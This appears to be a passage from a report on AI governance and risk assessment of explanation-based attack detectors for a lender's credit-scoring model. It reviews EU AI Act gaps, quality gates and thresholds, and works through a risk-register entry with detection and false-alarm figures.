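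Canada's assessment for automated government decisions is one of the more concrete examples. Officials answer 51 questions about risks and 34 about safeguards, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, the highest level requires outside peer review and plain-language explanations. These explanations are for the person affected by the decision and would not help an official determine whether someone had manipulated the input.

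The Lund University review *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* examined how 219 peer-reviewed papers from 2020 to 2025 use explanations. Most concern deployed systems, especially monitoring and support for users' decisions, and far fewer concern training or pre-release auditing. The review's tables list only 11 papers on pre-release auditing, compared with 25 on explaining how software groups similar data.

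The reviewers also found few links between stages. An audit may reveal which features an attacker could exploit, but that information reaches the people monitoring the deployed model in hardly any study. If an audit of the lender's model shows that it relies heavily on the length of employment an applicant reports, for example, the monitoring team should watch that feature's attributions more closely than the rest.

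Many of the monitoring studies in the review use SHAP to explain anomalies in industrial equipment, such as ship engines and district heating. These studies are only a partial guide to security because a failing engine, unlike an attacker, does not adapt to the detector.

The review compares this research with the requirements of the AI Act as follows.

| Article of the AI Act | Support in the research | Main gap |
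|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Largely unexplored | Risk assessments do not use the explanations |
| 13, transparency | Moderate but uneven | Operators do not store explanations |
| 14, human oversight | Largely unexplored | No means to intervene or override |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Partial and uneven | Tests cover the model and rarely its explanations |
| 72, monitoring after release | Mostly absent | Nobody monitors the explanations themselves |

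This comparison probably understates what is available. Most of the papers predate the Act, which helps explain why they do not address its articles. The reviewers also excluded preprints, which include much of the recent work on backdoors and probes. They did not grade the quality of the papers, so the table shows how much attention a subject has received but gives little evidence of how well the methods work.

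For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues interviewed 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes, mostly about industrial uses of AI. Data scientists who favoured explanation methods already used them extensively to trace errors in their models. Safety engineers generally did not know about these methods. Interviewees thought that explanations could support a safety argument but not establish one alone.

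The interviewees also disagreed about what to monitor. Some recommended checking the model and others the data. For some uses, they preferred to watch only a business measure, such as a factory's throughput, and investigate the AI if that measure fell. This would work badly against a careful fraudster, since a few bad loans hardly change a lender's total. The interviews come from a few industries and are more than three years old, so awareness may have improved since, but the later Lund review found the same lack of connection in research.

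### Six gaps and some proposals

**Quality.** Assessors have no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is good enough. The Lund reviewers found that many studies assume explanations are faithful without testing whether they are. Elia and colleagues propose MQG4AI, which places quality gates along a system's life cycle. At each gate, developers record a design decision, the information it depends on, its risks and how they evaluated it. One gate addresses the risk of unfaithful explanations by scoring LIME and SHAP on fidelity and robustness.

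This would at least make untested explanations visible in the records. But the score covers only two methods, and Elia and colleagues say their structure needs testing on more cases. As explained earlier, high robustness can also be a disadvantage for a detector.

**Thresholds.** Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. None of the instruments gives a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate for explanation-based detectors. A single number for all systems would make little sense, because a missed attack on a film-recommendation service does less harm than one on a hospital's system.

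Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, instead proposes that each organisation set measurable limits for every stage. A "metric gate" covers performance and safety, a "governance gate" covers legal and procedural requirements, and an "eco gate" covers carbon and water use. Breaching a limit has a defined consequence, such as blocking a release or restoring the previous version. The lender could require its detector to catch at least 75% of adaptive attacks in tests at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Catapang has not yet tested the framework but has published a protocol that fixes the success criteria in advance. The lender should also fix its criteria before testing, since a team that sees the results first can choose a threshold they already meet.

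**Threats to the explanation.** An attacker can target the explanation as well as the model and its data, but assessors may overlook this when they list threats. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to include it. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace the sequence of events that could lead to an accident and estimate its probability. For AI, assessors trace paths forward from a property of the system to a harm, and backward from the harm.

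The lender might trace the following path:

1. A fraudster submits several applications and collects the reasons given for each refusal.
2. From these, the fraudster learns which features matter and designs an application with both a high score and a normal-looking explanation.
3. The detector raises no alert, so staff skip the manual check.
4. The lender pays out a loan that nobody intends to repay.

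Each step suggests a safeguard. The lender could limit repeat applications, withhold exact attribution scores or check a random sample of approved loans by hand. The random checks are especially useful because they do not depend on the detector.

Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk by combining known failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. A neural network has no comparable parts, and an attacker may change tactics, so Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and require assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Choosing a band still requires judgement, but other assessors can use the record to see the reasoning behind it.

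**Ownership of alerts.** Some of Decker and colleagues' interviewees said that operators, service technicians, automation engineers or someone in a job that does not yet exist could be responsible for monitoring. Others thought only data scientists had the necessary skills, but many data scientists disliked taking responsibility for systems whose risks they found hard to test.

ETSI's explicability specification recommends identifying the party liable for resolving the impact of each logged event. This establishes who pays for or repairs the damage, but someone must also read the alert in time to stop the attack. If the lender's detector flags 88% of attacks and staff review only 90% of alerts before the money leaves, the lender stops about 79% of attacks. A risk register should therefore name a team, a deadline and a person who can suspend payments. The interviewees also wanted monitoring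 tools to show the type of incident, its urgency and a recommended action, which a list of SHAP values does not provide.

**Access for outside assessors.** An assessor who receives only a finished explanation cannot test it by changing the input. Some of Decker and colleagues' interviewees thought certifiers needed only a hidden set of test cases, while others expected certifiers to use explanation tools themselves. According to Annex B of the ETSI specification, it is reasonable for a high-risk system to be fully open to its assessors, but methods for protecting such an open model from theft are still under study.

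The AI Act is more restrictive. When an independent body carries out the assessment, Annex VII allows it access to the trained model and its parameters only if other reasonable means have proved insufficient. For credit scoring, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself. As a compromise, an outside assessor could run its own explanation software on the provider's computers, change inputs freely and take away only the results. This would also answer part of BSI's objection to using explanations in official assessments.

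Organisations can easily make the mistake of treating explanations for users as a security measure. The Lund reviewers found that Article 13, on transparency, was the best covered of the provisions they examined, and that studies with human participants most often measured whether people understood an explanation. A short explanation in plain words may be enough for a refused applicant, but a detector may need hundreds of attributions that no person could read. Good results in a user study are therefore not evidence of a good detection rate.

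The lender should enter these uses separately, with different tests and different owners. MQG4AI already has a field for an explanation's purpose. Its current options include validating a model, assessing how developers prepared the data, informing people about decisions and discovering new patterns. Adding "detecting attacks" as an option would make it harder to count one kind of evidence as the other.

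### One entry in a risk register

A risk register is the list in which an organisation records each risk, its size, its safeguards and its owner. Suppose the lender expects 200 attempts a year to manipulate its model and has a detector based on SHAP signatures. The detector caught 88% of attacks in the laboratory, but only 20% when testers knew about it and tried to avoid it. If $N$ is the number of attempts and $d$ the detection rate, the number missed is

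$$M = N(1-d)$$

The lender also assumes that one in ten missed attempts leads to a loss, averaging €20,000, and will accept no more than 50 missed attempts a year.

| | Laboratory figure | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 88% | 20% |
| Missed attempts | 24 | 160 |
| Expected loss | €48,000 | €320,000 |
| Within the limit of 50? | Yes | No |

The detection rate the lender uses determines whether it accepts the risk or has to spend more on safeguards. In a register that groups risks by order of magnitude, using the lower rate also moves the risk up a band, from tens of missed attempts to hundreds. Averaging the two rates would hide this difference.

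Some attackers will adapt and others will not. If the share who adapt is $q$, the expected number missed is

$$M = 24 + 136q$$

If a quarter of the attempts are adaptive, the detector misses 58. It stays within the limit of 50 only if fewer than about one attempt in five comes from an adaptive attacker. The lender may be able to judge whether that is plausible. Ordinary applicants who exaggerate their income probably know nothing about the detector, but an organised group that submits hundreds of applications may learn to avoid it. The share of adaptive attempts may also grow once the first successful method spreads.

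An assessor should demand evidence before accepting either figure.

| What to check | Before entering 24 missed | Before entering 160 missed |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | The same model, detector and threshold that the lender will use | The same, including manual review and limits on repeat applications |
| Attacks | Realistic false applications, with some types kept out of the detector's training | Attacks designed against both the model and the detector |
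| Attacker's knowledge | A record of what the testers did not know | A record of what they knew, how many queries they made and how long they had |
| Sample | The number of attacks tested and the uncertainty | The same, plus the results of the most successful attack separately |
| False alarms | The rate on recent, genuine applications | The rate at the same threshold |
| Independence | Raw results that someone else can check | Testers who gain nothing from a good result |

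The uncertainty in the 88% depends on the size of the test. If the figure comes from 36 detections in 41 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%, so the lender should expect between 11 and 51 misses. Fifty-one misses would exceed the limit even without an adaptive attacker. If the figure comes from 880 detections in 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 20 to 28 misses.

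The 20% figure is also uncertain, because a stronger team or a longer test might lower it. It covers only the detector, so the assessor should ask what share of all attempts got past both the detector and the model. If the testers needed direct access to the model's weights and real applicants have none, 160 may be too pessimistic. The assessor can then enter a lower number, provided the register records the assumption that the weights remain secret and someone checks that assumption.

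The same entry should include the false alarm rate, because it determines whether staff can keep up with the alerts. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones, as with the other detectors of manipulated inputs. The entry also needs a retest date, since attributions for honest applicants can drift and change the false alarm rate even if the detector stays the same.

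Finally, the assessor should find out where the 200 comes from. If the lender counted the attempts its detector caught and added an estimate of those it missed, the 200 depends on the same uncertain detection rate. Suppose staff confirmed 176 attacks last year. That implies 200 attempts if the detector catches 88% of them, but 880 if it catches only 20%, with 704 going undetected. The lender needs an estimate that does not rely on the detector, and manual checks on a random sample of approved loans could provide one.
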